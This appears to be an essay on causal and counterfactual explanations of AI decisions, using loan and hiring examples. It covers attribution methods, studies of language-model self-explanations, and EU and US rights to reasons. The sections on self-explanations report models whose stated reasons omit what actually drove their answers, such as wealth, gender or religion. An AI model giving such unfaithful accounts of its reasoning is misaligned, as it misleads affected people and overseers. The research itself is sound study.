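If a contrastive question usually reflects what someone expected, an explanation might work better when it starts from that expectation. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tests this idea on people who make decisions with help from an AI system. The explanations show how the system's reasoning differs from the answer a person would probably have given. Compared with ordinary explanations, which deal only with the system's answer, they improved people's decision-making skills without making their decisions less accurate.

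This result supports choosing a foil based on what people are likely to believe. But it concerns skill at the task, and people can get better at a task without learning what caused a particular output. Earlier research on understanding a system instead supports explanations without such a foil. Van der Waa and colleagues report that Lim and colleagues found rules more helpful when they explained why a system had behaved as it did than when they explained why it had not done something else that people expected. The two results are compatible if contrasts with people's expectations are better for teaching a task than for explaining a model. Testing this would require measuring both task skill and understanding of the model in the same experiment.

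Although Sara is not trying to become a better judge of loan applications, an explanation could usefully start from what she expected, particularly if she was wrong. If she expected a loan because she has never missed a payment, the bank could tell her that its model does not use payment history. No list of causes drawn from her form would mention this.

### One cause or all of them

None of these experiments compared a complete list of causes with a short one, so they do not show whether Baron's full list would help people more than one or two causes would. The nearest evidence comes from a 2023 experiment by Bove and colleagues that used a loan application. Kölmel and colleagues report that people who explored several counterfactuals understood more than people who saw only one, by an objective measure and in their own opinion, and were more satisfied. That is a good reason to tell Sara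 about her savings and debt as well as her income. But a few counterfactuals give no assurance that nothing else mattered, and Baron asked for a complete list to provide that assurance.

Other findings suggest that a list can be too long. Warren and colleagues mention a study in which people seemed to prefer counterfactuals that changed three or four inputs. According to van der Waa and colleagues, another study found that people relied too much on a system when its rules included too many factors, and too much on themselves when the rules included too few. Tešić and Hahn, who gave people only one factor at a time, expect more complex counterfactuals to take longer to read and be less satisfying. They also think such counterfactuals might be less likely to give people false beliefs about causes in the world.

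It is also uncertain whether these findings apply to people with something at stake. The volunteers in the insulin, driving and salary experiments imagined someone else's situation or judged invented cases, and the students worked with letters of the alphabet. A refused applicant may read an explanation more carefully than the participants did, or may look only for what confirms her suspicions.

A direct test could give one group of refused applicants a single cause and another group the full list of causes, with a guarantee that no other input mattered. Researchers could recruit people who already held a false suspicion, such as that the bank had refused them because of their title, and ask them a week later whether they still believed it. This would be more informative than asking them to name the causes with the explanation still in front of them, because the second group could read out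 the answer. Learning that income was a cause gives people no reason to drop the suspicion, but a complete list does, provided that they notice their title is missing from it and trust the guarantee.

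## Language models: text as input and explanations written by the model

Suppose Sara also applies for a job as a bookkeeper, and the employer uses a language model to decide whom to interview. A language model learns from a vast amount of text to predict how a text continues, and it can write answers to questions about a document. The employer gives the model Sara's CV and the job description, and it answers "reject". Sara wants to know why it answered "reject" rather than "interview".

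Sara's loan form had six boxes, so its inputs were clear, but the text of a CV can be divided in several ways. We could treat each word as an input, or each sentence, or each concept, such as her gender, which may appear in her name, a pronoun and the name of her school. What someone must know for full causal understanding depends on which division we choose. The form also recorded what Sara lacked, such as a guarantor. But if her CV doesn't mention spreadsheets, no word or sentence in it can be the cause of her rejection, even if adding a line about them would have got her an interview.

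Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same CV can get different answers on different runs. Woodward's definition allows for this, because a cause may change only the probability of an output, but measuring that probability takes many runs. Because a model's explanations can vary too, *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against treating a single run as conclusive evidence that an explanation is faithful, meaning true to how the model reached its answer.

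### Removing passages

One way to find causes in a text is to remove parts of it and see whether the answer becomes less likely. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) usually divide the text into sentences, remove a random selection of them to make each of several versions, and record how probable the original answer is given each version. They then fit a weighted sum to the results, as LIME does, and use each sentence's weight as its score. They add a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, because they found that usually only a few sentences matter to any one statement. In one example, 32 versions were enough for a text of 98 sentences, while removing each sentence in turn would have taken 98 versions. However, they tested the method on question answering and news summaries, and a judgement about a whole CV may depend on more of the text.

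Suppose the model tends to reject people who have taken a career break, and Sara's CV includes the sentences "I left my job in 2024 to care for my father", "I am returning to work after two years away" and "I sing in a choir". Either of the first two sentences is enough to reveal her break.

| Sentences removed | Probability of "reject" | Weighted sum's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.89 |
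| Father | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Two years away | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Choir | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Father and two years away | 0.20 | 0.33 |

The choir sentence can also be removed from each version, which makes eight versions in all, but removing it never changes the probability. ContextCite fits its sum to the logarithm of the odds. A probability of 0.80 means odds of 4 to 1, and 0.20 means 1 to 4. If we use all eight versions and leave out the penalty, the first two sentences each score about 1.39, the natural logarithm of 4, and the choir sentence scores 0. Including either of the first two sentences therefore multiplies the estimated odds of rejection by 4.

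If we removed only one sentence at a time, all three would score 0, and Sara would wrongly conclude that her career break had made no difference. ContextCite finds the effect because some of its versions lack both sentences about the break. But its estimates wrongly imply that deleting just one of them would help her. She would have to delete both, because they are parts of a single cause. If we had divided the CV into concepts instead of sentences, "career break" would have been one input and a cause by itself.

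Cohen-Wang and colleagues also distinguish passages that cause a statement from passages that support it. If the model misread "two years away" and wrote that Sara had been in prison, nothing in her CV would support the statement, but removing the misread sentence would make the model less likely to write it. A list of supporting passages would not show her where the mistake came from.

Later methods build on these scores. *SelfCite* (2025) describes a simple way to turn them into a short list of cited sentences, which would be easier for Sara to use. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) estimates the effect of removing a passage by using the model's attention weights, which govern how much it draws on each earlier word as it writes. This takes less than half as long as running the model once. But the result is still a prediction, so an applicant who wants to contest a decision should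 ask for the model to be rerun without the passage.

### Rewriting a concept

Removal cannot show what the model would have done with a different CV, such as the same one from a man. That requires rewriting every passage that reveals the concept, in this case gender, and leaving the rest unchanged. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman, each with a short description. Across 100 runs, it chose the man 26% of the time. When they swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, in 70% of runs. Gender was therefore a cause of the model's answers in Woodward's sense.

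Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of test in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. Their program has a language model read a few applications and suggest concepts that might matter, then creates two versions of each application, one with more of a given concept and one with less. They tested seven models on 1,336 pairs of CVs and job descriptions. Five of the models favoured women and five favoured applicants with names associated with Black people, typically by about 3 to 5 percentage points, and the models usually didn't give gender or race as a reason.

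This average does not show whether Sara's gender affected her own result. A difference of 4 points means that gender did not change the model's answer for most applicants, unless many changes in opposite directions cancelled out. The employer would have to rewrite Sara's CV and run the model on both versions many times to find out about her case.

It is also hard to change only one concept in a text. Arcuschin and colleagues used a language model to check for rewrites that altered something else, and this check removed 42% of the proposed concepts. Sometimes the other changes are deliberate. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) generates CVs from a diagram of how concepts affect each other, so that changing one concept also changes those that depend on it. If gender affects work experience in the diagram, the rewritten CV describes the different career that the person might have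 had. Comparing the model's outputs for the two CVs then reflects both how gender might have changed the person's career and how the model responds to the CV. Baron's definition requires a narrower comparison, in which Sara's career stays the same.

### Whether the model cites the real causes

Sara could also ask the model why it rejected her. Its answer would be fluent but could be wrong about what caused the rejection. In the nursing example, GPT-3.5's explanations referred to skills, character and age, and never to gender.

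Matton and colleagues tested this more widely by comparing how much changing or removing each concept in a question shifted the model's answers with how often the model's explanations cited that concept as a reason. They used a correlation to measure how well the two agreed. It is 1 if the model cites concepts in exact proportion to their effects and 0 if there is no linear relationship.

| Model | Questions about people | Medical questions |
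|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

These figures are imprecise because there were only 30 questions of each type. For example, the range for GPT-4o on questions about people is 0.24 to 0.86, so the table is weak evidence about which model is best. All three models are also old now.

In one case, GPT-4o read about a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and was asked who was generally incompetent. It nearly always declined to choose and never cited the men's wealth, although wealth had by far the largest effect on its answers. Without the information about wealth, it often picked the man who had asked for help. Its explanations always cited the men's tasks, which had almost no effect. Someone who believed these explanations would have attributed the answers to the tasks instead of to wealth.

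Arcuschin and colleagues found something similar in loan decisions when they studied the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 two applications that differed only in one sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one, citing the applicant's ratio of debt to income, and approved the other on the grounds that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Over 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When religion changed the decision, the reasoning cited it only 12.4% of the time. An applicant who read only the rejection would have no reason to suspect that religion had mattered.

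### Whether the change it proposes would work

A model can also write its own counterfactual explanation, and we can check the change it proposes by running the model on the changed input.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, asked seven models, including GPT-4.1 and o3, to predict incomes, house prices and heart disease from two to four inputs, and to say how those inputs would have to change to alter each prediction. With so few inputs, the researchers could run every possible combination and find the smallest change that would work. When the models were asked for any change that would work, their proposals for the income task succeeded 97% of the time on average, but were usually much larger than necessary. For example, to get a house valued at over $1.5 million, o3 often set the floor area and the numbers of floors, bedrooms and bathrooms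 all to their maximum. When asked for the smallest change, the models changed too little, and their success rate on incomes fell to 36%.

Random variation does not explain most of these failures. For Llama 3.3 70B, 91% of the unsuccessful income proposals also failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. The stronger models could compare the sizes of changes almost perfectly, but they seemed unable to predict their own answers. Telling one model to make such predictions as it reasoned raised its success rate on house prices only from 21% to 23%.

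If the bank's model explained itself like this, it might correctly tell Sara that she would have got a loan with an income of 500, savings of 500 and no debt, but she would not learn which of the three changes mattered. Or it might tell her, falsely, that an income of 62 would have been enough. She would still gain partial understanding, because her income was a cause. The success rate of such proposals therefore doesn't measure how often they identify causes.

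*Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) tested seven open models on six datasets. For decisions about individuals, such as whether to grant a loan, five of the models proposed changes that worked 84% to 90% of the time, while the other two models' changes worked less than 40% of the time. For income predictions from census data, Llama 3.3 70B's changes worked 67% of the time in a new conversation, but 99% when its earlier answer and proposal were still in the conversation. If Sara checked an explanation by asking the model again in the same conversation, she could easily be falsely reassured.

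Larger models may be better at counterfactual self-explanation. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to edit film reviews and pairs of sentences so that their own classification of the text would change. Each doubling of model size was associated with an increase of about 12 percentage points in success rate. Mayne and colleagues, who required the smallest change, found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its success. In the first study, telling a model to identify its reasons first made its edits smaller and closer to the words that people had marked as important, but those edits changed its answer less often. An explanation can therefore look more sensible to a human reader while being less accurate about the model.

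### Whether training helps

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, tried to train two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, to report what influenced their answers. They added a word such as "secretly" or a hint such as "My teacher believes the answer is A" to a question and checked whether the answer changed. During training, they rewarded an explanation for mentioning the addition if it had changed the answer, and for leaving it out if it had not. The correlation between an addition's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation rose from near zero to as much as 0.66.

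Training the models only to answer yes or no when asked whether an addition had changed their answer also worked, but those models still left the addition's influence out of their explanations. Sara would have to ask about her gender directly, and she would do that only if she already suspected it mattered.

The improvement also carried over poorly from one kind of addition to the other. Llama's correlation on hints was only 0.18 after training on single words, and Qwen showed no such effect. Training a model to mention a hint's influence in its explanations may therefore do little to make it mention the influence of an applicant's name. During training, Cheah and colleagues judged influence by the original model's answers. They point out that some of the gain may have come from changes in the models' decisions rather than better explanations.

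Another approach is to train the model to imitate good explanations. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) bases these explanations, including counterfactual ones, on the word that a feature attribution method ranks as most influential. But nobody has explanations known to be fully faithful, and a model trained on ones built this way could learn the attribution method's mistakes.

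### Predicting what the model will do

Even an incomplete explanation may help someone predict a model's other answers. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, mostly about health, work and money. Five other models predicted the answer to the second case from the answer to the first, once with the explanation and once without it.

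The explanations raised prediction accuracy for all 18 models, by 4 to 11 percentage points, which was 11% to 37% of the largest possible improvement. For example, if accuracy rose from 70% to 79%, the gain would be 9 of a possible 30 points, or 30%. A model's own explanations helped slightly more than those written by a different model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that the explanations contain some information about the model that an outsider could not work out from its answer.

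But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. When GPT-5.2 was asked whether a car should swerve, it let the car continue and kill four men instead of four women. It wrote that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), human participants predicted GPT-4's answers to variations on yes-or-no factual questions, first without its explanation and then with it, and were more accurate with it. Two language models given the same task also improved, the weaker one by about 30 percentage points and the stronger one by about 15. However, an explanation of a factual answer often states facts that also answer variations on the question, which is less likely when the explanation is of a judgement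 about a person.

Correct predictions also do not require true beliefs about causes, as the example of the loan broker who trusted in titles showed. Sara could still use the model's explanation as a list of possible causes to test. If it cites her career break, the employer can remove both sentences about the break and run the model again several times in new conversations. The employer should also test factors that the explanation leaves out, because testing only the cited ones would have missed gender in the nursing example.

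## Contesting a decision: legal rights, protected traits and proxies

Banks and employers can test their models in all these ways, but applicants usually cannot. What an applicant learns therefore depends largely on what the law requires an institution to tell her. Two European laws and one American law give people like Sara a right to reasons, but not to the complete list of causes that Baron thinks she needs to contest a decision.

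### The European right to an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Under Article 15(1)(h), a person can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a fully automated decision about her if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. Before the EU adopted its AI Act, AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, reported disagreement about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation at all. The Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that it does.

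The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-rating company, had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, which could hardly explain a refusal. An expert advising a court in Vienna thought CK should receive the data the company had used, its formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list scores it had calculated by the same rule over about a year, so that CK could check all this.

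The Court of Justice held that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied, so that CK could understand which of her personal data it had used. The court said the right is mainly meant to let people express their view of a decision and contest it.

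The court added that the judges in Vienna could find it sufficient to tell CK to what extent a variation in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, and it contrasts the actual result with another one. But the court did not require every explanation to include this information, or specify how many variations a company has to report. A bank might satisfy the court by telling Sara that an income of 64 would have got her a loan, or it might also have to tell her about savings and debt. The longer answer better meets the court's demand for all relevant information, but the court also demands concision.

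A list of the data a model uses can also include items that have no effect on its output. Sara's bank feeds her title into its model, so the list might well include title, although it has no effect on anyone's score. The advantage of such a list is that if it includes everything the model received, nothing missing from it can have been a cause in Baron's sense.

### The AI Act and its start date

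The EU's AI Act adds another right (European Commission, *Article 86*). It covers decisions that an institution bases on a high-risk AI system's output, even when a human has the final say. The person affected can demand clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken". Systems that assess creditworthiness count as high-risk, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). The right applies only where EU law does not already provide it, so it matters most when a loan officer or recruiter makes the decision with a model's help.

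The phrase "main elements" suggests the main causes at most, and the article doesn't require a contrast. Sara's bank could perhaps comply by telling her that its officer relied on the model's score and that the score was low mainly because of her income.

She probably cannot rely on Article 86 yet. Formally, it has applied since 2 August 2026. It is one of the remedies in the Act's ninth chapter, as Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)* shows, and the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* gives it no later date. But *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, which now start on 2 December 2027 for credit and hiring. The amendment also exempts operators of high-risk systems already in use by then, unless the design of those systems changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities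 must comply by August 2030 in any case.

On a literal reading, a private bank does not have to give Sara an explanation under Article 86 in December 2026, and it may never have to if it does not change the design of its current model. A court might read the exemption more narrowly, since the legislators explained it mainly as a way to let companies keep selling existing systems. Until a court does so, the GDPR is the safer basis for a request if the decision was fully automated.

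### Specific reasons in American credit law

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to a statement of specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to give the principal reasons, and saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The official commentary on the regulation sets no fixed number of reasons but suggests that more than four are unlikely to help. The reasons must be factors the lender actually considered, but the lender need not explain how or why they counted against the applicant.

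Under the commentary, a lender can choose the principal reasons in more than one way. One way is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, and report the factors on which she scored furthest below average. Sara's feature attribution was based on the same comparison, so her letter would list income and debt as the reasons and leave out savings.

Alternatively, the lender can compare Sara with applicants who only just passed. Suppose these applicants average 66 in income, 18 in savings and 200 in debt, which gives them 64 points. Sara is 6 points behind them on income, level on debt and 2 ahead on savings, so her letter would mention only income. Both letters would be true and lawful.

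This method finds causes of a low score, which are not always causes of a refusal. If the bank compared Lena, whose income is 30, to the average applicant, her refusal letter would also list debt as a reason, even though no reduction in debt could have got her a loan.

| Law | How many causes? | Is a contrast required? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | No set number, but the person must learn which of her data the institution used | No, though telling her what would have changed the result may be enough |
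| AI Act, Article 86 | The main elements of the decision | No |
| US Regulation B | The principal reasons, usually no more than four | No, though lenders may choose the reasons by comparing her with other applicants |

### Whether contesting requires all the causes

Baron concludes that an explanation must come with a guarantee that it includes every cause of the decision. One important way to contest a decision, Baron argues, is to show that an input such as race or age played a part when it should have played none. Suppose Alex suspects that an American bank refused him because of his race, but the bank's letter gives income and debt as the reasons. Both may be real causes, but race may have been another. If Alex knows only some of the causes, he cannot tell whether he has these grounds for a challenge. He needs to know before he starts, because a challenge can be expensive.

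The argument is right that an incomplete list of causes cannot rule out race as a cause, but it does not follow that Alex needs a complete one. If he learns that race was a cause, he has grounds for a challenge, and the other causes add little to them. If race was not a cause, being reliably told so would save him the expense of a challenge. When the model never receives race as an input, he can learn this from the list of data that the Court of Justice requires, without any search for causes.

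The full list is more useful to someone who does not know what to suspect. Sara might never think to ask whether a bank had counted the time of day she applied, but she could object to it if she saw it on a list. Baron's argument therefore supports giving people a complete answer about any input they ask about, and some way to discover the inputs they would not have thought of. A list of the data used could reveal those inputs with less work than a list of all the causes.

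To contest a wrong figure, a person needs to see the data the bank used. The Court of Justice of the European Union treats this access as part of a person's general right to see their own data, which is separate from the right to an explanation.

### A model that uses postcode instead of race

In Baron's version of the example, Alex's form has boxes for both his race and his address. A European bank would normally have to leave race out, because the GDPR forbids fully automated decisions based on ethnic origin except in limited circumstances. Suppose the bank deletes the box for race and trains a new model. The model scores income, savings and debt as Sara's does, but takes 10 points from anyone whose postcode is in a certain part of the city. Alex lives there, and most of the residents belong to his ethnic group.

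| Input | Alex's value | Points | Value that would have got him a loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 60 | +60 | 64 |
| Savings | 25 | +25 | 29 |
| Debt | 150 | −15 | 110 |
| Postcode | in the penalised area | −10 | anywhere else |
| Total | | 60 | |

Each of the four inputs is an individual cause of the bank's refusal, and there are no other causes. If the bank gives Alex this list, he has full causal understanding by Baron's definition. The list contains no protected trait, and the bank can truthfully guarantee that race was neither a cause nor part of one.

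Baron also suggests checking a model before anyone uses it, by testing whether an input such as race is a cause in any case. This model would pass, because the test works by changing inputs and race is not one of them. This is therefore a different problem from a bank rigging its distance measure to keep race out of its explanations, which the full list would expose.

The list is still useful to Alex, because he can see from it that he would have got a loan with the same finances if he had lived elsewhere. An American letter that gave only the principal reasons might have left this out. He can now ask the bank why it considers where people live.

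But he cannot learn from the list who else lives in the penalised area, or how many of them lose loans because of it. He would see the same list if the area's residents were a cross-section of the city. A proxy made up of several inputs would be harder to notice. If the bank removed postcode as well, a flexible model might combine the applicant's school, employer and phone company into an equally good proxy for race, and each entry on the list would look harmless.

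### Evidence from groups

To find out whether the postcode rule disadvantages Alex's group more, someone has to compare many applicants. Suppose 1,000 people from his group and 1,000 others apply. In each group, 200 applicants have between 64 and 73 points before the bank looks at their postcodes, so they will get a loan unless they live in the penalised area. Of these applicants, 70% of those in Alex's group live there, compared with 10% of the others.

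| | Alex's group | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Too few points for a loan at any address | 300 | 200 |
| Lose a loan because of their postcode | 140 | 20 |
| All refusals | 440 | 220 |

The refusal rates are 44% and 22%, but the groups also differ in their finances, so this gap alone does not show the effect of the postcode rule. Without the rule, the rates would have been 30% and 20%, so the rule accounts for 12 of the gap's 22 percentage points. The bank can calculate this by running its model twice on every applicant, once with the real postcode and once with a postcode from outside the area, and adding up the results by group. This is the same intervention that showed postcode to be a cause in Alex's case.

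Figures like these could support a claim of indirect discrimination. Under the EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000, this occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. The bank might reply that people in the area repay less often than others with the same finances. To show this, it would need evidence about repayment. It has none for the 160 people it refused because of their postcodes, but it does have some for residents who had enough points to get a loan despite the deduction. Whether the rule is justified is a separate question from whether it caused the refusals.

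Alex cannot make the comparison because he has only his own file. The bank may not be able to make it either if it has never recorded anyone's race. The European Union eased this difficulty in July 2026 by adding Article 4a to the AI Act, which lets institutions that use AI systems process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be good enough. They must also keep the sensitive data from other parties, so Alex could not inspect the records behind the result.

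The new article permits such tests but does not require them of a bank that merely uses a system. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, this leaves bias detection to the companies' discretion. Public bodies that enforce anti-discrimination law can request documents about AI systems through market surveillance authorities. For now, these documents may contain little about a bank's model, because the EU has postponed the duty to document high-risk systems.

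### Whether race affected the address

Even the group figures do not show that Alex would have got a loan if he had been of another race. Whether he would have depends on why he lives where he does, a question about the world that Baron sets aside.

Suppose landlords in the rest of the city have turned Alex away because of his race. Then his race affected his address, which led the bank to refuse him the loan. Now suppose instead that newcomers to the city, whatever their race, tend to settle in the penalised area because it has the cheapest housing, and that Alex's racial group includes more newcomers. A newcomer of another race would probably have had the same kind of address, and the bank would have refused him too. Alex's list of causes and the table of refusals could be identical in both situations.

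Evidence about housing would help to tell them apart. For example, researchers could send applicants of different races but similar means to the same landlords and compare their answers. Holland and Rubin's doubt about what it would mean for someone to have been of another race would still apply, so the question about Alex may not have a precise answer. A claim of indirect discrimination avoids this difficulty because it depends on how the rule affects the group, not on what would have happened to Alex if he had been of another race.

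### Trade secrets, gaming and cost

Institutions have their own reasons to disclose less. A bank may have spent a great deal on its model, and some explanations would reveal how it works. If Sara learns that she needed another 4 in income, another 4 in savings or 40 less in debt, and guesses that the model adds up points, she can work out that income and savings count equally and that debt counts a tenth as much. A list of the inputs that caused the decision would not reveal these weights, so the bank has more reason to avoid telling people which changes would have been enough.

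The Court of Justice rejected trade secrecy as a general excuse for withholding information. It ruled out an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. A company that considers information secret must instead show it to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's and decides how much she may see. This procedure could also help with Baron's guarantee. An applicant has little reason to trust a bank's own assurance that it has left nothing out, but an authority with access to the model could check that assurance.

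Applicants might also use an explanation to game the system. Someone who learns that the bank penalises her postcode could give her cousin's address, which would raise her score without making her any more likely to repay. Paying off a debt, by contrast, may make her a safer borrower. The risk of gaming is a reason to be careful about disclosing inputs that people can easily fake, but a weak reason to hide the others. Even for postcodes, the bank could ask for proof of address instead of keeping the rule secret.

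The last objection concerns the amount of computation required. The Court of Justice held that the complexity of a model does not relieve a company of its duty to explain, but it did not require the exhaustive search that Baron proposes. The group comparison takes much less computation than that search. It requires 4,000 runs of the model for the 2,000 applicants in the example, and the result is relevant to all of them.

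Baron points out that challenging a decision burdens applicants too. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not given CK the information she was entitled to. She then had to return to court to enforce the ruling, and in February 2025 she was still waiting for a proper explanation of why she was refused a €10-a-month phone contract.

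## Whether causal understanding should be the central aim of explainable AI

A law can require a bank to explain its decisions without settling what the explanations are mainly for. One answer is that they should give people causal understanding, and the argument for it is short:

1. Explainable AI should help affected people understand why a model gave the output it did.
2. A person understands why something happened only if she has a true belief about what caused it.
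3. Explainable AI must therefore give affected people causal understanding.

Baron develops this argument from a claim in *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Chou, Moreira and colleagues, 2021), a review of methods for generating counterfactual explanations. Chou and colleagues borrow the term "causability" from Holzinger and colleagues, who use it for how well an explanation gives a human expert a specified level of causal understanding. They propose that people can understand an explanation only if it has this property. Baron adds the second premise, a philosophical reason to believe the proposal.

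### What the argument supports

The second premise requires very little. In Baron's wording, the person must believe "that for some q, q caused p". On a literal reading, Sara would meet this condition just by believing that something caused her refusal. Baron must mean that she has a particular cause in mind, but she can meet that condition without an explanation too. She already knows that the bank refused her partly because she applied, since it could not have refused her otherwise. We can exclude this answer by requiring the cause to fit her foil. Applying does not explain why the bank refused her rather than giving her a loan, because she had to apply to get either result. Her income does fit, and a true belief about her income alone would be enough to meet the condition.

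The argument therefore supports only partial causal understanding. Baron wants full understanding because he thinks people need it to contest decisions, which is a separate argument.

A necessary condition also need not be a central aim. Sara cannot understand a letter in a language she doesn't read, but that does not make translation the central aim of explainable AI. A necessary condition might deserve most of a field's effort if existing methods usually failed to meet it, but this one is easy to meet, because any true counterfactual explanation without redundant changes identifies at least part of a cause. Baron does not claim that causal understanding is the central aim. He calls true beliefs about causes "one good-making feature" of explanations and allows that there are others.

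Chou and colleagues would reply that existing methods fail. They classified 25 methods and counted only one as causal. The rest, they say, offer spurious correlations instead of causes and effects. But this criticism seems to be about causes in the world. One of their examples is an X-ray model that had learned to detect a metal token used by technicians. The token does not make anyone ill, so its link with illness is spurious. But if removing it changes the model's output, it is a cause of that output, and an explanation that cites it gives people a true causal belief about the model. Shmueli, Martens and colleagues (2025), in *From What Ifs to Insights*, point out that researchers in causal inference and in explainable AI use and interpret counterfactuals differently. Many of the 24 methods that failed Chou and colleagues' test could still pass Baron's.

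The review also reports mixed evidence on whether causal information helps people. In experiments by Zheng and colleagues, it improved the decisions of people with no prior beliefs about a task, but not those of people who already knew the subject. This suggests that an explanation's value depends on what its reader already believes. However, the experiments tested decisions, so the experienced participants may still have understood the information.

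### Karimi's two theorems

Karimi claims, more ambitiously, that explainable AI as a whole is "causality in disguise". Karimi thinks the true causal model of the relevant system is the standard for a correct explanation, though many people blame the field's disagreements on the lack of any such standard. This kind of causal model has the variables and functions of Halpern and Pearl's structural models, plus the probabilities of the outside factors it takes as given.

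Karimi reduces the field to six questions, two for each of three subjects.

| Subject | Karimi's questions | An example from Sara's bank |
|---|---|---|
| Data | What explains the distribution of the data? What factors generate it? | Why do applicants with higher incomes tend to have more savings? |
| Model | How does the model turn inputs into outputs? How do its internal mechanisms work? | How does debt affect the score? |
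| Decision | Why did the model make this decision? Why would it have differed with another input? | Would Sara have got a loan with an income of 64? |

Let M be the true causal model and Q(M) the answer it implies to a question Q. Karimi calls an answer accurate and complete if it is exactly Q(M), and then states two theorems.

- **Sufficiency:** Anyone with full access to M can give accurate and complete answers to all six questions. This assumes that M has no causal loops, that no unmeasured factor influences several variables at once, and that the outside factors are well defined.
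- **Necessity:** If another model differs from M in at least one function, or in the probabilities of the outside factors, it cannot give an accurate and complete answer to at least one of the six questions.

Sufficiency follows almost immediately from the definition. If a complete answer is whatever M implies, someone who has M only needs to work out what it implies. The only substantial step is Pearl's earlier result that a model of this kind determines the answers to questions about frequencies, interventions and counterfactuals.

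The necessity theorem also assumes that, for any two different models in the class under consideration, at least one of the six questions has different answers. This already implies that any model in the class other than M gets some question wrong, so there is nothing left to prove.

The assumption can also fail. Suppose a borrower's actual income is her salary plus luck, and luck is equally likely to be 5 or −5. A rival model subtracts luck instead of adding it. If a borrower has a salary of 60 and an actual income of 65, her luck was 5 under the first model and −5 under the rival, but both imply that with a salary of 64 she would have had an income of 69. Although their functions differ, the models give the same counterfactuals, the same frequency for each income, and the same predictions for interventions such as employers raising salaries. Karimi can exclude such pairs from the class,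 but then the theorem is close to the tautology that only a model with the right answers gives the right answers.

Even if we grant the assumption, a wrong model might fail on only one question out of six. Suppose an analyst has the bank's exact formula but a false theory of why people repay loans. She will get something wrong about the data, but she can still tell Sara exactly which changes would have got her a loan.

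This gap matters because M describes how the data arose, whereas Sara is asking about the model the bank trained on those data. Karimi distinguishes the causal model of the world from that of the AI system, but his proof puts the system's inputs, internal layers and outputs into the same causal model as everything else. That combined model would answer Sara's question, but she needs only the part that leads from her form to the refusal. His reasons for thinking causal knowledge is hard to get do not apply to this part. For example, he warns that a hidden factor could affect both the inputs and the output, or that the output could affect the inputs. Neither can happen when the bank types in a different income and reruns its model.

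Karimi describes research on the internal workings of neural networks as a successful case of exact causal discovery. He says the difficulty is that people cannot follow billions of small components, which is a problem of summarising causes that researchers can already find.

He anticipates the complaint that the theorems are circular and replies that they set an ideal. He compares this ideal to the Bayes optimal classifier, which makes as few errors as the true probabilities allow. Researchers rarely have that classifier, but they try to approach it. The comparison is fair, but an ideal is most useful when we can tell which of two attempts is closer to it. Researchers can compare classifiers by counting their errors on new cases. They could compare two explanations of Sara's refusal similarly, by counting how often each leads to correct predictions about changed forms. This would require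 the bank's model, but not a causal model of society. Questions about the world are harder, because several causal models often fit the same data equally well, as Karimi acknowledges.

He also accepts that people often need much less than the ideal. How much causal knowledge an explanation needs depends on the person's objective, and explanations based on correlations may be enough for someone who only wants to detect patterns or biases. This is sensible, but it means that an explanation is good if it serves the person's objective, and a complete causal model is only one way to do that.

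### Explanations that cite no causes

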